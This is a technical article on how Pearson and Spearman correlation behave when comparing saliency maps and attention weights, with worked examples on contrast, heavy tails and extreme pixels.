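# Pearson and Spearman correlation for comparing saliency maps

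## How Pearson and Spearman correlation compare two saliency maps

A saliency map is an array of scores for how much each pixel, patch or word of an input mattered to a model's output. If an image classifier labels a photograph "dog", the map might put high scores on the dog's face and low ones on the grass behind it. The map is called a heatmap when it is drawn in colour over the photograph. Researchers often want to know how similar two maps are. They may be comparing two explanation methods on one network, one method on two networks, or a network's map with a record of where people looked. It is hard to judge this similarity reliably by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that an edge detector, which depends on neither a model nor training data, produces images strikingly similar to those of some saliency methods.

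Researchers often compare two saliency maps by computing a correlation coefficient. Pearson correlation, written $r$, uses the scores themselves, while Spearman correlation, written $\rho$ (rho), uses their order. The two can differ widely on the same pair of maps. The gap is the difference $\rho - r$, which is positive when rank agreement is higher than linear agreement and negative when it is lower.

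### Where the scores come from

A gradient map records how steeply a class score changes with a small change in each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the absolute value of that slope and, for colour images, kept the largest value across the colour channels, so no value in the map is negative. They aimed to "rank the pixels" by influence, which seems closer to Spearman, which compares ranks, than to Pearson.

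Integrated gradients add up slopes along a path instead of taking the slope at one point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, move in a straight line to the real input $x$, and give pixel $i$ the score

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha ,$$

where $F$ is the model's output. These scores can be negative, and they sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.

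*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the feature maps from a late layer of the network, weights each by its average gradient, adds the weighted maps together and sets every negative total to zero. The result is coarse (14 × 14 cells in the networks the paper describes), and users enlarge it to the size of the image by interpolation.

Attention scores are the weights a language model gives its input words when it averages their internal representations. They are positive and sum to one. People often read them as importance scores, which Jain and Wallace (2019) dispute in *Attention is not Explanation*.

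"Saliency map" also has an older meaning, a map that predicts where people will look in a picture. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) analysed eight ways of scoring these maps, including Pearson correlation. Their findings about the arithmetic of Pearson correlation apply to any pair of maps.

### From two arrays to one number

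To correlate two maps, one first brings them to the same size and then reads each off row by row into a list, so that entry $i$ in both lists belongs to the same pixel. If the lists are $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and $b_1,\dots,b_n$, with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, then pixel $i$ deviates from the two means by $u_i = a_i-\bar a$ and $v_i = b_i-\bar b$, and the Pearson correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2\;\sum_i v_i^2}} ,$$

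which is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) applies this formula, pixel by pixel, to risk heatmaps from the model GPT-4o and averaged human gaze heatmaps for 33 images.

Flattening the maps into lists discards their spatial layout, so shuffling both lists in the same way changes neither coefficient. If a hot spot sits ten pixels further left in one map than in the other, neither coefficient reflects how close the two spots are unless they are wide enough to overlap.

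For Spearman, one replaces every score by its rank, from 1 for the lowest to $n$ for the highest, and puts the ranks through the same formula. Equal scores share the average of the ranks they occupy. In the example that de Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016), in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, give, the two smallest values are equal and both get rank 1.5. Without ties the formula shortens to

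$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} ,$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks.

Grad-CAM cuts negative values to zero, which can leave a large part of the map tied and limit its Spearman correlation with another map. Suppose a share $p$ of one map's pixels are exactly zero, and the other map has no ties and is consistent with the first map's order. Spearman is still below 1 because the tied pixels all receive their average rank, which removes the rank variance within the tied block. That variance is $p^2$ of the full rank variance and applies to a share $p$ of the pixels, so the loss is $p^3$ of the total. The highest possible correlation is then about $\sqrt{1-p^3}$, or 0.94 when half the map is zero and 0.70 when four fifths of it is. This limit doesn't apply to two Grad-CAM maps with zeros on exactly the same pixels, since the same pixels tie in both.

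### Six pixels by hand

For example, the six-pixel maps $A$ = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and $B$ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 have means of 3.5 and 10.5.

| Pixel | $a$ | $b$ | $a-3.5$ | $b-10.5$ | Product | Rank in $A$ | Rank in $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2.5 | −9.5 | 23.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −1.5 | −8.5 | 12.75 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | −0.5 | −6.5 | 3.25 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −1.25 | 4 | 4 |
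| 5 | 5 | 16 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 8.25 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 32 | 2.5 | 21.5 | 53.75 | 6 | 6 |

The products sum to 100.5. The squared deviations sum to 17.5 for $A$ and 703.5 for $B$, so

$$r = \frac{100.5}{\sqrt{17.5 \times 703.5}} = \frac{100.5}{110.96} = 0.91 .$$

Every pixel has the same rank in both maps, so every $d_i$ is zero and $\rho = 1$. Pearson's $r$ is 0.09 lower. Pixel 4 contributes negatively to $r$ because it lies above the mean in $A$ but below the mean in $B$, where the one large value raises the mean.

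### What each coefficient ignores

Add a constant to every score in a map and the mean rises by the same constant, so the deviations stay put. Multiply every score by a positive constant and the constant comes out of the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels. Pearson is therefore blind to shift and to positive rescaling, and so is Spearman, since neither operation reorders anything. The usual normalisation of a map to the range 0 to 1 (subtract the minimum, divide by the range) is a shift followed by a rescaling. It turns $B$ into roughly 0, 0.03, 0.10, 0.23, 0.48, 1, and its correlation with $A$ is still 0.91. A study that normalises each map before comparing a pair has changed neither coefficient. (This is no longer true if it pools the scores of many inputs into one list, because then each map gets its own shift and scale.)

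Spearman correlation also stays the same under any monotone transformation that keeps the values in order. For example, taking the base-2 logarithm of $B$ gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which raises the Pearson correlation with $A$ from 0.91 to 1 and leaves Spearman at 1. Bylinskii and colleagues likewise list Pearson as invariant to linear transformations but not to arbitrary monotonic ones.

Taking absolute values can change both coefficients a great deal if a map has negative scores, because a pixel at −3 can move from the bottom of the ranking to the top. For this reason, Adebayo and colleagues report Spearman correlation both with and without absolute values.

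Spearman correlation tests whether two saliency maps rank their pixels in the same order, and Pearson correlation tests whether their values are proportionally spaced. Pearson's $r$ equals 1 only when every difference between two pixels in one map is the same positive multiple of the corresponding difference in the other. The values themselves need not match, since multiplying one map by ten leaves $r$ unchanged. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* gives a medical example, in which two instruments for measuring how fast people can breathe out produce readings with $r = 0.94$. This does not mean the instruments agree, because $r$ measures the strength of a relation, while agreement requires the points to lie on the line of equality.

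A coefficient that does penalise differences in level and scale exists. Penn State's *Concordance Correlation Coefficient for Measuring Agreement* gives it as

$$\rho_c=\frac{2\sigma_{XY}}{\sigma_{XX}+\sigma_{YY}+(\mu_X-\mu_Y)^2} ,$$

where $\sigma_{XY}$ is the covariance, $\sigma_{XX}$ and $\sigma_{YY}$ are the variances, and $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ are the means. For $A$ and $B$ the covariance is 16.75, the variances are 2.92 and 117.25, and the means are 7 apart, so $\rho_c = 33.5/169.2 = 0.20$. The same six pixels thus score 1, 0.91 or 0.20, depending on how much of the scale one wants to count.

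Ignoring scale seems reasonable for most saliency maps, since the overall size of a gradient depends on how the model happens to scale its output. Integrated gradients, however, sum to the change in the model's output. If one image changes the output by 0.9 and another by 0.09, two maps with the same pattern differ tenfold in size. That difference is meaningful, but $r$ is still 1. Adebayo and colleagues, who normalise their maps to the range −1 to 1, acknowledge that this can hide the link between the sum and the output, but argue that it doesn't affect how people perceive the pictures. That argument is fair for visual comparison, but comparing the amounts requires a different measure.

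### How much each pixel counts

The invariances say what the coefficients miss. They do not say which pixels decide the result, and this matters more for real maps. Rewrite Pearson with standardised scores, $z_i = (a_i - \bar a)/s_a$ and $w_i = (b_i - \bar b)/s_b$, where $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the standard deviations:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i w_i .$$

Pearson correlation multiplies each pixel's deviations from the mean in the two maps, measured in standard deviations, and averages these products over all pixels. A pixel ten standard deviations above the mean in both maps adds 100 to the sum being averaged, while a pixel a tenth of a standard deviation above the mean in both adds 0.01. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the pixels' ranks. Because ranks are evenly spaced, no standardised rank in a large map without ties exceeds $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.73), so no pixel can add more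 than 3.

In an image of 224 × 224 pixels (50,176 in all), a single pixel 100 standard deviations above the mean in both maps would add 0.20 to Pearson's $r$ but at most 0.00006 to Spearman's $\rho$. A pixel that extreme is unusual, but a small patch of very high scores is fairly common and has the same effect.

In the six-pixel example, pixel 6 contributes 53.75 of the numerator's 100.5, more than half. Raising its score in $B$ from 32 to 320 lowers $r$ from 0.91 to 0.68, while $\rho$ stays at 1 because the pixel already ranked highest. Large values can also keep Pearson high. If one map is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 100 and the other is 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 100, the first five pixels are in exactly opposite order, but Pearson is 0.997 and Spearman is −0.14.

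A high Pearson value shows that the pixels far from the mean, usually the hot spots, coincide and have roughly proportional scores. It doesn't show that the two maps rank their pixels in the same order, since the pair just given has a nearly perfect $r$ without doing so. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which reports only Pearson when comparing model maps with human gaze, nevertheless takes a high value to mean that salient and non-salient points occur "in the same relative order and position".

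Statisticians have measured this sensitivity under the heading of robustness. Croux and Dehon, in *Influence functions of the Spearman and Kendall correlation measures*, give the effect on Pearson of a small amount of contamination at a point $(x, y)$, for jointly normal data with correlation $r$, both variables having mean 0 and variance 1:

$$xy-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2}\,r .$$

With $r = 0.5$, the effect on Pearson is −37.5 for a point at (5, −5) and −150 at (10, −10), and it keeps growing as the point moves farther out. The corresponding effect on Spearman levels off at about 4.5 in size. In simulations with 100 points and a true correlation of 0.8, replacing 1% of the points with outliers at (5, −5) gave Pearson a typical error of 0.37, compared with 0.07 for Spearman converted to the same scale.

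A single point also changes Pearson more than Spearman in milder cases. De Winter and colleagues drew 200 points with $r = 0.231$ and $\rho = 0.222$, then added one more, trying every position on a grid from −5 to 5 in both directions. Pearson ranged from 0.100 to 0.312, and Spearman only from 0.204 to 0.233.

The usual reason in that literature for considering Spearman safer, that an extreme value may well be a mistake, does not automatically apply to saliency maps. The extreme pixels in a saliency map are often the ones the method identifies as decisive, while the order of the thousands of low-scoring background pixels may be mostly noise. Because Spearman gives background pixels as much weight as the hot spot, it can limit the influence of the decisive pixels while letting noise in the background affect the result.

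*DifFRACT* (2026), a study of how internal features influence one another in diffusion models, found this happening in real attribution scores when it compared predicted influences with measured ones. The median Pearson correlation was 0.76 for features in the model's text stream and 0.78 for those in the image stream, while the median Spearman correlations were 0.56 and 0.69. In the text stream's scatter plots, a tight cluster of high-influence pairs keeps Pearson high, while the low and middling pairs are widely spread and their order is noise, which lowers Spearman. Someone who saw only the Spearman figures would think the text predictions were much worse than the image predictions, but they are about as good for strong influences.

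### The gap to expect from normal data

How large does a gap have to be before it means something? A natural yardstick is the case in which both sets of scores are jointly normal, the bell-shaped distribution in which any relation between the two is a straight line plus noise. There Spearman follows from Pearson exactly:

$$\rho = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2} .$$

In a very large map, a pixel's rank divided by $n$ is the probability that a randomly drawn pixel scores lower. The Spearman correlation then equals $12P - 3$, where $P$ is the probability that a pixel scores higher than one random pixel in the first map and higher than another, independently drawn, in the second. The two score differences are jointly normal. Each has twice the variance of a single score, but their covariance is the same as that between the two maps' scores, so their correlation is $r/2$. Two normal variables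 with correlation $c$ are both positive with probability $\frac14 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin c$. Setting $c = r/2$ and substituting this probability for $P$ in $12P - 3$ gives the formula.

Under this relation, $\rho$ is slightly closer to zero than $r$. A Pearson correlation of 0.20 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.191, and 0.80 corresponds to 0.786. The difference is greatest where the curve has slope 1, at $r = 2\sqrt{1-9/\pi^2} = 0.594$. There $\rho$ is 0.576, which is 0.018 below $r$, as de Winter and colleagues report.

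The difference between Pearson and Spearman is slightly larger for small maps. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives the expected Spearman value for $n$ independent normal pairs. With a true $r$ of 0.594, the expected $\rho$ would fall only from 0.576 to 0.573 for an unenlarged Grad-CAM map, which has 196 cells. For a ten-word sentence, it would fall to 0.53, while the expected Pearson value would be 0.57.

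Joint normality is not a realistic model of saliency scores. Absolute gradients cannot be negative, Grad-CAM maps can contain many exact zeros, and attention weights must sum to one. Van den Heuvel and Zhan (2022), in *Myths About Linear and Monotonic Associations*, also warn against matching Pearson to linear relations and Spearman to monotone ones. They show that Pearson is the better test of dependence for some nonlinear monotone relations, and that the rank coefficients are better for some linear ones. They are concerned with detecting whether two variables are related at all, which is seldom in doubt for two maps of the same image, but their examples are a good reason not to automatically attribute a gap between the Pearson and Spearman values to nonlinearity.

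The normal model is still a useful benchmark because it predicts which coefficient will be larger. For positively correlated maps, it predicts that Spearman will be lower than Pearson, by at most 0.02 when the maps are large. If $r$ is 0.50, for example, the predicted $\rho$ is 0.48. If $\rho$ is instead 0.80, the difference must come from something the model leaves out, such as a difference in contrast or a few extreme pixels.

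## Two maps with the same ordering and different contrast

Two maps that rank every pixel identically can have a much lower Pearson correlation than the 0.91 in the six-pixel example. If a map has no negative scores, raising every score to a positive power $k$ keeps the ranks the same, so the Spearman correlation between the original and the new map is 1. A power above 1 increases contrast by shrinking low scores relative to high ones. The Pearson correlation depends on $k$ and on the distribution of the original scores.

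### An even map

Suppose the original scores $u$ spread evenly over 0 to 1, with as many pixels near 0.1 as near 0.9. The average of $u^m$ is then $1/(m+1)$, so the original has mean $1/2$ and variance $1/12$. The copy has mean $1/(k+1)$ and variance

$$\frac{1}{2k+1}-\frac{1}{(k+1)^2}=\frac{k^2}{(2k+1)(k+1)^2},$$

and the covariance of the two maps is

$$\frac{1}{k+2}-\frac{1}{2(k+1)}=\frac{k}{2(k+1)(k+2)}.$$

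Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations cancels $k$ and $k+1$, which leaves

$$r=\frac{\sqrt{3(2k+1)}}{k+2}.$$

This gives a Pearson correlation of 0.97 for $k=2$, 0.92 for $k=3$ and 0.66 for $k=10$. The last value is still fairly high, given that the tenth power pushes half the pixels below 0.001 while the maximum stays at 1.

### A heavy-tailed map

Many saliency maps have very unevenly distributed values. *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019) compares histograms of heatmap values from several methods, after rescaling each heatmap to the range 0 to 1. The values from Grad-CAM, plain gradients and Deep Taylor are concentrated near zero and become gradually less frequent towards 1.

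In a heavy-tailed map, a small share of the pixels accounts for most of the variance. A convenient model is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the scores are normally distributed. If those logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, the top 2% of pixels account for about 60% of the variance, compared with about 6% in the even map.

Let $Z$ be a standard normal variable, and let the two maps have scores $e^{sZ}$ and $e^{tZ}$. Both rise with $Z$, so they have the same order. The average of $e^{aZ}$ is $e^{a^2/2}$, which gives a covariance of

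$$e^{(s+t)^2/2}-e^{s^2/2}e^{t^2/2}=e^{(s^2+t^2)/2}\,(e^{st}-1).$$

The variances are $e^{s^2}(e^{s^2}-1)$ and $e^{t^2}(e^{t^2}-1)$. Dividing as before gives

$$r=\frac{e^{st}-1}{\sqrt{(e^{s^2}-1)(e^{t^2}-1)}}.$$

Raising a map to the power $k$ multiplies the logarithms of its values by $k$, so squaring a map with $s=1$ gives $t=2$ and cubing it gives $t=3$. The formula gives $r=0.67$ for the square and 0.16 for the cube. Cubing therefore lowers Pearson by 0.08 on the even map and by 0.84 on this one.

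The difference comes from how much each operation concentrates the scores. In the lognormal map with $s=1$, the top 1% of pixels hold 9% of the total score, rising to 37% after squaring and 75% after cubing. A few pixels account for nearly all the variance of the cubed map, while the variance of the original is spread more widely, so the two maps' deviations from their means are no longer close to proportional.

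These lognormal figures are limits for an infinitely large map, and real maps can differ greatly from them. Most of the cubed map's theoretical variance comes from pixels whose logarithms are about six standard deviations above the mean, but a 224 × 224 map would typically have none beyond about 4.3 standard deviations. The table gives the corresponding figures for a 224 × 224 map and a 14 × 14 map whose scores sit at evenly spaced percentiles of the lognormal distribution with $s=1$.

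| Copy | Even map | Lognormal, 196 cells | Lognormal, 50,176 pixels | Lognormal, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Cubed | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

So Pearson values from a coarse map and a fine map aren't directly comparable, even if the maps' scores follow the same distribution and are rescaled the same way.

Squaring a map lowers $r$ substantially only when the pixel values have a long, thinning tail, and having many pixels near zero is not enough. The method proposed in the plant-disease paper gives heatmaps with 72% of pixels at exactly zero, 15% between 0.2 and 0.3, and 13% above 0.9. If we set the two upper groups to 0.25 and 0.95, the map and its square still correlate at $r=0.98$. The correlation stays high because the map has nearly two levels, and any rescaling of a two-level map is linear, since a line can pass through any two points.

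### Where the rescaling comes from

Some saliency methods square their scores. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested squared versions of gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, and noted that squaring ranks pixels in the same order as taking absolute values. Comparing a squared gradient map with an absolute gradient map is therefore the case $k=2$ above. This doesn't hold for a comparison with the signed gradient map, because squaring changes the order of signed values.

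Squaring scores before averaging them can also change how pixels rank. SmoothGrad averages the scores from several noisy copies of an image, while SmoothGrad-Squared squares each score first. If a pixel scores 1 and −1 on two copies, its average is 0 and its average square is 1. A pixel that scores 0.5 on both copies has an average of 0.5 and an average square of 0.25, so it ranks above the first pixel under SmoothGrad and below it under SmoothGrad-Squared.

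The benchmark shows that such reordering is substantial. Hooker and colleagues replaced the top-ranked pixels of every image with the average colour, retrained the classifier on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Only the order of the scores affects this test. When they used gradient maps on Food 101, a set of food photographs, and replaced 90% of the pixels, accuracy was 83% for SmoothGrad and 8% for SmoothGrad-Squared. If both methods had ranked the pixels alike, the altered images would have been the same. Contrast alone therefore can't explain a gap between Pearson and Spearman for these two methods.

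Attention weights involve a power transformation that is easier to overlook. A language model turns raw matching scores $x_i$ into attention weights with the softmax function, which *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines with a temperature $\tau$:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{x_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/\tau}}.$$

Halving the temperature $\tau$ squares every numerator. The new denominator is the same for every word, so it only rescales the weights, which doesn't change the Pearson correlation. Halving the temperature therefore has the same effect on the correlation as squaring the weights, and dividing it by three has the same effect as cubing them.

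The lognormal formula is also a reasonable model for softmax attention. Nahshan, Kampeas and Haleva (2023) show in *Linear Log-Normal Attention with Unbiased Concentration* that softmax weights are approximately lognormal if the vectors the model compares are normal, the sequence is long and the spread of the scores is moderate. In their account, the standard deviation of the log weights at temperature $\tau$ is $1/\tau$. If two attention patterns have the same ordering but temperatures of 1 and 0.5, then $s=1$ and $t=2$, and their Pearson correlation over a very long text is about 0.67.

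Such differences can arise within one model. When Nahshan and colleagues trained a small version of the language model RoBERTa, its attention temperature fell during training. Attention maps from an early and a late checkpoint could therefore differ in contrast even where they rank the words alike. Some methods lower the temperature on purpose, such as the one in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), which adapts it to make attention sharper. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) notes that softmax tends towards many zeros at very low temperatures. Once small weights round to exactly zero, they tie, and Spearman correlation falls too.

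A difference in contrast between attention maps may well matter, because a word with a weight of 0.9 contributes more to the average than a word with a weight of 0.3, even if each is the top word in its map. Here a low Pearson value reflects a real difference in how the model weights words.

That is harder to argue when the contrast comes from the display. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) clips scores at the 99.5th percentile of their absolute values so that isolated spikes do not wash out the rest of the picture. *LibraGrad* (2024) sets negative scores to zero, divides by the 99th percentile and caps the result at 1. Both methods are sensible for drawing a map, but they affect the correlation if someone compares the saved pictures instead of the raw scores. For the lognormal map with $s=1$, clipping the top 0.5% of pixels produces a map whose Pearson correlation with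 the original is 0.95 and whose Spearman correlation is 1 to six decimal places.

Heavier clipping can make Spearman lower than Pearson. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) sets every pixel below the 80th percentile to one low value and every pixel above the 99th to one high value. Clipping the same lognormal map this way gives a Pearson correlation of 0.89 between the original and displayed maps, but a Spearman correlation of only 0.70, because four fifths of the displayed pixels are tied.

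### Testing whether contrast explains the gap

If contrast is the cause, undoing it should close the gap. The usual way is to take the logarithm of both maps and compute Pearson again. Where one map is a power of the other, $b=ca^k$, the logarithms satisfy

$$\log b=\log c+k\log a,$$

which is a straight line, so $r$ rises to 1. The slope of the line is the exponent $k$. For two attention patterns it is the ratio of their temperatures.

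Logarithms don't work on zeros or negative scores, so they fail on most Grad-CAM maps. They also stretch the bottom of the scale. If most scores lie between 0.01 and 1, their natural logarithms lie between −4.6 and 0, but a background pixel at 0.000000001 becomes an outlier at −20.7. A square or cube root stretches low scores less and works on zeros. Replacing both maps by their ranks always removes the difference between Pearson and Spearman, because Spearman is Pearson computed on ranks. The informative test is a simple transformation chosen in advance, since ranking removes the difference whatever its cause.

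Two maps can have the same contrast even when taking logarithms brings Pearson close to Spearman. Suppose their logarithms are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8 instead of 1, so that the orders differ somewhat. The lognormal formula still holds with $e^{0.8st}$ in place of $e^{st}$. Pearson is 0.41 with $s=1$ and $t=2$, and 0.44 with $s=t=2$, which gives the maps equal contrast. In both cases, Spearman is 0.79 and taking logarithms raises Pearson to 0.80. Pearson is low in the second case because the heavy tails magnify ordinary disagreement among the highest scores.

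To distinguish the two cases, we can sort each map's scores from lowest to highest, regardless of pixel, and correlate the two sorted lists. The result is the highest Pearson correlation that any arrangement of those scores could produce. Lecture notes from TU Graz (2020) state the general theorem that, for two given distributions with finite variance, Pearson correlation is highest exactly when both variables rise together. For $s=1$ and $t=2$ the maximum is 0.67, so most of the shortfall from 1 would remain even if both maps ranked the pixels identically. For $s=t=2$ the maximum is 1, so the whole shortfall comes from disagreement about which pixels get which scores. Sorting also works on maps with zeros or negative scores and requires no choice of transformation.

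The theorem also gives a lower bound on the Pearson correlation, which is reached when one map exactly reverses the order of the other. For $s=1$ and $t=2$ the bound is −0.09. Two attention patterns with these values that rank the words in exactly opposite order would thus have a Spearman correlation of −1 but a Pearson correlation near zero, as if they were unrelated.

### Is Pearson only for straight lines?

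Van den Heuvel and Zhan reject the rule that Pearson is for linear relations and Spearman for monotone ones, and the rule works badly on the even map. The relation between $u$ and $u^2$ is curved, yet a straight line accounts for 94% of the variance in the squared map ($r^2=15/16$). A Pearson correlation of $r=0.97$ therefore does not show that two maps are linearly related, and a curved relation does not necessarily produce a low value.

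The lognormal map shows the limits of their objection. With the same curves, $u^2$ and $u^3$, Pearson falls to 0.67 and 0.16. Pearson therefore depends as much on the distribution of the scores as on the shape of the relation. This is a problem for the simple rule, but it equally means that the objection doesn't justify using Pearson on heavy-tailed maps without checking.

Van den Heuvel and Zhan have in mind using correlation to test whether two maps are related, and even 0.16 is clear evidence that these two are. Over 50,176 independent pixels, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.0045, and 0.16 is about 36 times that. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, which weakens the evidence, but probably not enough to put the relationship in doubt. But someone comparing two explanations wants to know how similar they are, and 0.16 is a poor measure of that when every pixel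 has the same rank in both maps.

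## Two maps that differ in a few extreme pixels

As in the six-pixel examples, one very high score can keep Pearson correlation high if both maps share it, or lower the correlation if only one map has it. The effect is larger when the score is higher relative to the number of pixels.

### A spike in one map

Take two identical maps of $n$ pixels with standard deviation $s$, and pick a pixel whose score is exactly average. Raise it by $M$ in one map and leave it alone in the other. The covariance stays at $s^2$, because the pixel's deviation in the unaltered map is zero and so is its product. The variance of the altered map grows to about $s^2+M^2/n$. (The exact increase is smaller by a factor of $1-1/n$, since the spike also lifts the mean a little.) Therefore

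$$r=\frac{s^2}{s\sqrt{s^2+M^2/n}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+M^2/(ns^2)}} .$$

If two maps of $n$ pixels are identical except that one has a single-pixel spike $\sqrt n$ standard deviations high, their Pearson correlation $r$ is about 0.71, because the spike accounts for half the variance of its map. That height is 7 standard deviations in a 7 × 7 map and 224 in a 224 × 224 map.

Spearman depends only on how many places the pixel climbs. If it starts in the middle of the ranking and ends at the top, its rank changes by $(n-1)/2$, and each of the $(n-1)/2$ pixels it overtakes drops one place. The squared differences sum to $(n^2-1)/4$, which gives

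$$\rho = 1-\frac{1.5}{n},$$

or 0.97 for 49 pixels and 0.99997 for 50,176. Even a jump from the very bottom to the top costs only $6/(n+1)$, which leaves $\rho$ at 0.88 in the 49-pixel map.

In the lognormal map with $s=1$, the highest of 50,176 pixels is only about 33 standard deviations above the mean, far short of the 224 at which a single pixel brings $r$ down to 0.71. But if $k$ average pixels rise by $M$, $kM^2$ replaces $M^2$ in the formula, so raising 1% of the map's pixels from the average by ten standard deviations also brings $r$ to 0.71, while Spearman stays at about 0.985.

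Enlarging a coarse map does not reduce the effect of its spikes either. If we copy each cell of a 7 × 7 map into a block of 32 × 32 pixels, every product and every squared deviation appears 1,024 times, so both coefficients stay the same. A hot cell of 7 standard deviations is therefore still enough to bring $r$ to 0.71, although the map now has 50,176 pixels. Smooth interpolation blurs the block edges, so the figure is then only approximate.

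### A spike in both maps

Now start with two unrelated maps, whose covariance is zero, and raise the same average pixel by $M$ in both. The covariance becomes $M^2/n$ and each variance becomes $s^2+M^2/n$, so

$$r=\frac{M^2/n}{s^2+M^2/n} .$$

The Pearson correlation is 0.5 at $M=\sqrt n\,s$ and 0.9 at three times that height. If the other pixels' ranks are uncorrelated, Spearman rises only to $3/(n+1)$, or 0.06 for 49 pixels. That is too small to distinguish from chance, since correlations between unrelated 49-pixel maps have a standard deviation of about 0.14.

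Both results are cases of one formula. Let $r_0$ be the correlation before the change, and let $p$ and $q$ be the heights of the spikes in the two maps, in units of $\sqrt n$ standard deviations. For a spike on the same pixel,

$$r=\frac{r_0+pq}{\sqrt{(1+p^2)(1+q^2)}} .$$

If the spikes fall on different pixels, the term $pq$ drops out.

| Spike height, in units of $\sqrt n\,s$ | Identical maps, spike in one | Identical maps, spikes on different pixels | Unrelated maps, shared spike |
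|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Two maps can have a Pearson correlation of 0.50 whether they agree at all but two pixels or at only one pixel. Their Spearman correlation is close to 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second.

### Bounded and unbounded influence

The influence function of a coefficient is the rate at which the coefficient changes as a tiny share of the data moves to a chosen point. For Pearson, it is the expression quoted earlier from Croux and Dehon, $xy-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2}r$. A spike of $m$ standard deviations in one of two identical maps has $x=0$, $y=m$ and $r=1$, so the function equals $-m^2/2$. One pixel is a share $1/n$ of the map, so the predicted fall is $m^2/2n$, which matches the first term in the expansion of the formula derived above. For a spike shared by unrelated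 maps, the function equals $m^2$. Both values grow in magnitude without limit as $m$ increases.

For the same two cases, Spearman's influence function is −1.5 and +3, regardless of the spike's height. These values match the $-1.5/n$ and $3/(n+1)$ found by counting ranks.

An influence function is a slope, so it describes the effect of small disturbances. At $m=\sqrt n$ it gives a predicted fall of 0.5 in Pearson correlation, but the actual fall is 0.29. "Unbounded" means that any share of pixels, however small, can change $r$ substantially if their values are high enough, although $r$ always stays between −1 and 1.

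Bounded influence limits the effect of each pixel, but a large group of pixels can still change Spearman substantially. At a true correlation of 0.8, the maximum influence in Croux and Dehon's formula is 5.1, so outliers making up 5% of the data could shift Spearman by about 0.26. In their simulations with 5 of 100 points at (5, −5), the typical error was 0.26 for Spearman, converted to Pearson's scale, and 1.01 for Pearson. With 10 such points, the errors were 0.49 and 1.29. A hot region covering a tenth of an image can therefore lower both coefficients.

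Spearman's advantage disappears when the discrepant points are not extreme. Croux and Dehon also replaced 10% of the points with ones that had ordinary values but the opposite correlation, and both coefficients were then off by about 0.10.

Heavy tails make Pearson vary more from sample to sample than Spearman, even without added outliers. De Winter and colleagues repeatedly sampled two exponentially distributed variables with a true Pearson correlation of 0.4. Pearson's standard deviation across samples was 13.5% larger than Spearman's with 18 points, 26.0% larger with 213 and 27.3% larger with 1,000. When the true correlation was 0.8, it was 38.9% larger with 1,000 points.

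They found the same in a survey of 9,077 drivers, most of whom said they "never" made a given error. In samples of 200 drivers, the sample Pearson correlation differed from the Pearson correlation of all 9,077 by 0.070 on average, while the sample Spearman correlation differed from that same Pearson value by 0.061. These figures do not carry over directly to saliency maps, whose pixels are not a random sample. But they suggest that Pearson values for heavy-tailed maps will vary more from image to image, and that an average over a few images is less reliable.

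### Which methods produce isolated spikes

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) reports that a few pixels in raw gradient maps have much higher gradients than the average. The paper also tracks the gradient at one pixel as the image changes too slightly for a person to notice. That gradient fluctuates sharply, even when measured as a fraction of the largest gradient in the map.

Part of the cause is how networks shrink their internal maps. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so the whole gradient passes back to one position, whereas average-pooling divides it among them all. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the variation in saliency maps occurs at fine scales, averaged over 1,000 images. Gradient-based maps had more fine-scale variation than maps from methods that only alter the input and measure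 the change in output. When they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling in the image classifier ResNet50, the fine-scale variation in its gradients fell. A fine checkerboard of two mild values would also score high on this measure, so the evidence that some pixels are extreme comes from Smilkov and colleagues' observation.

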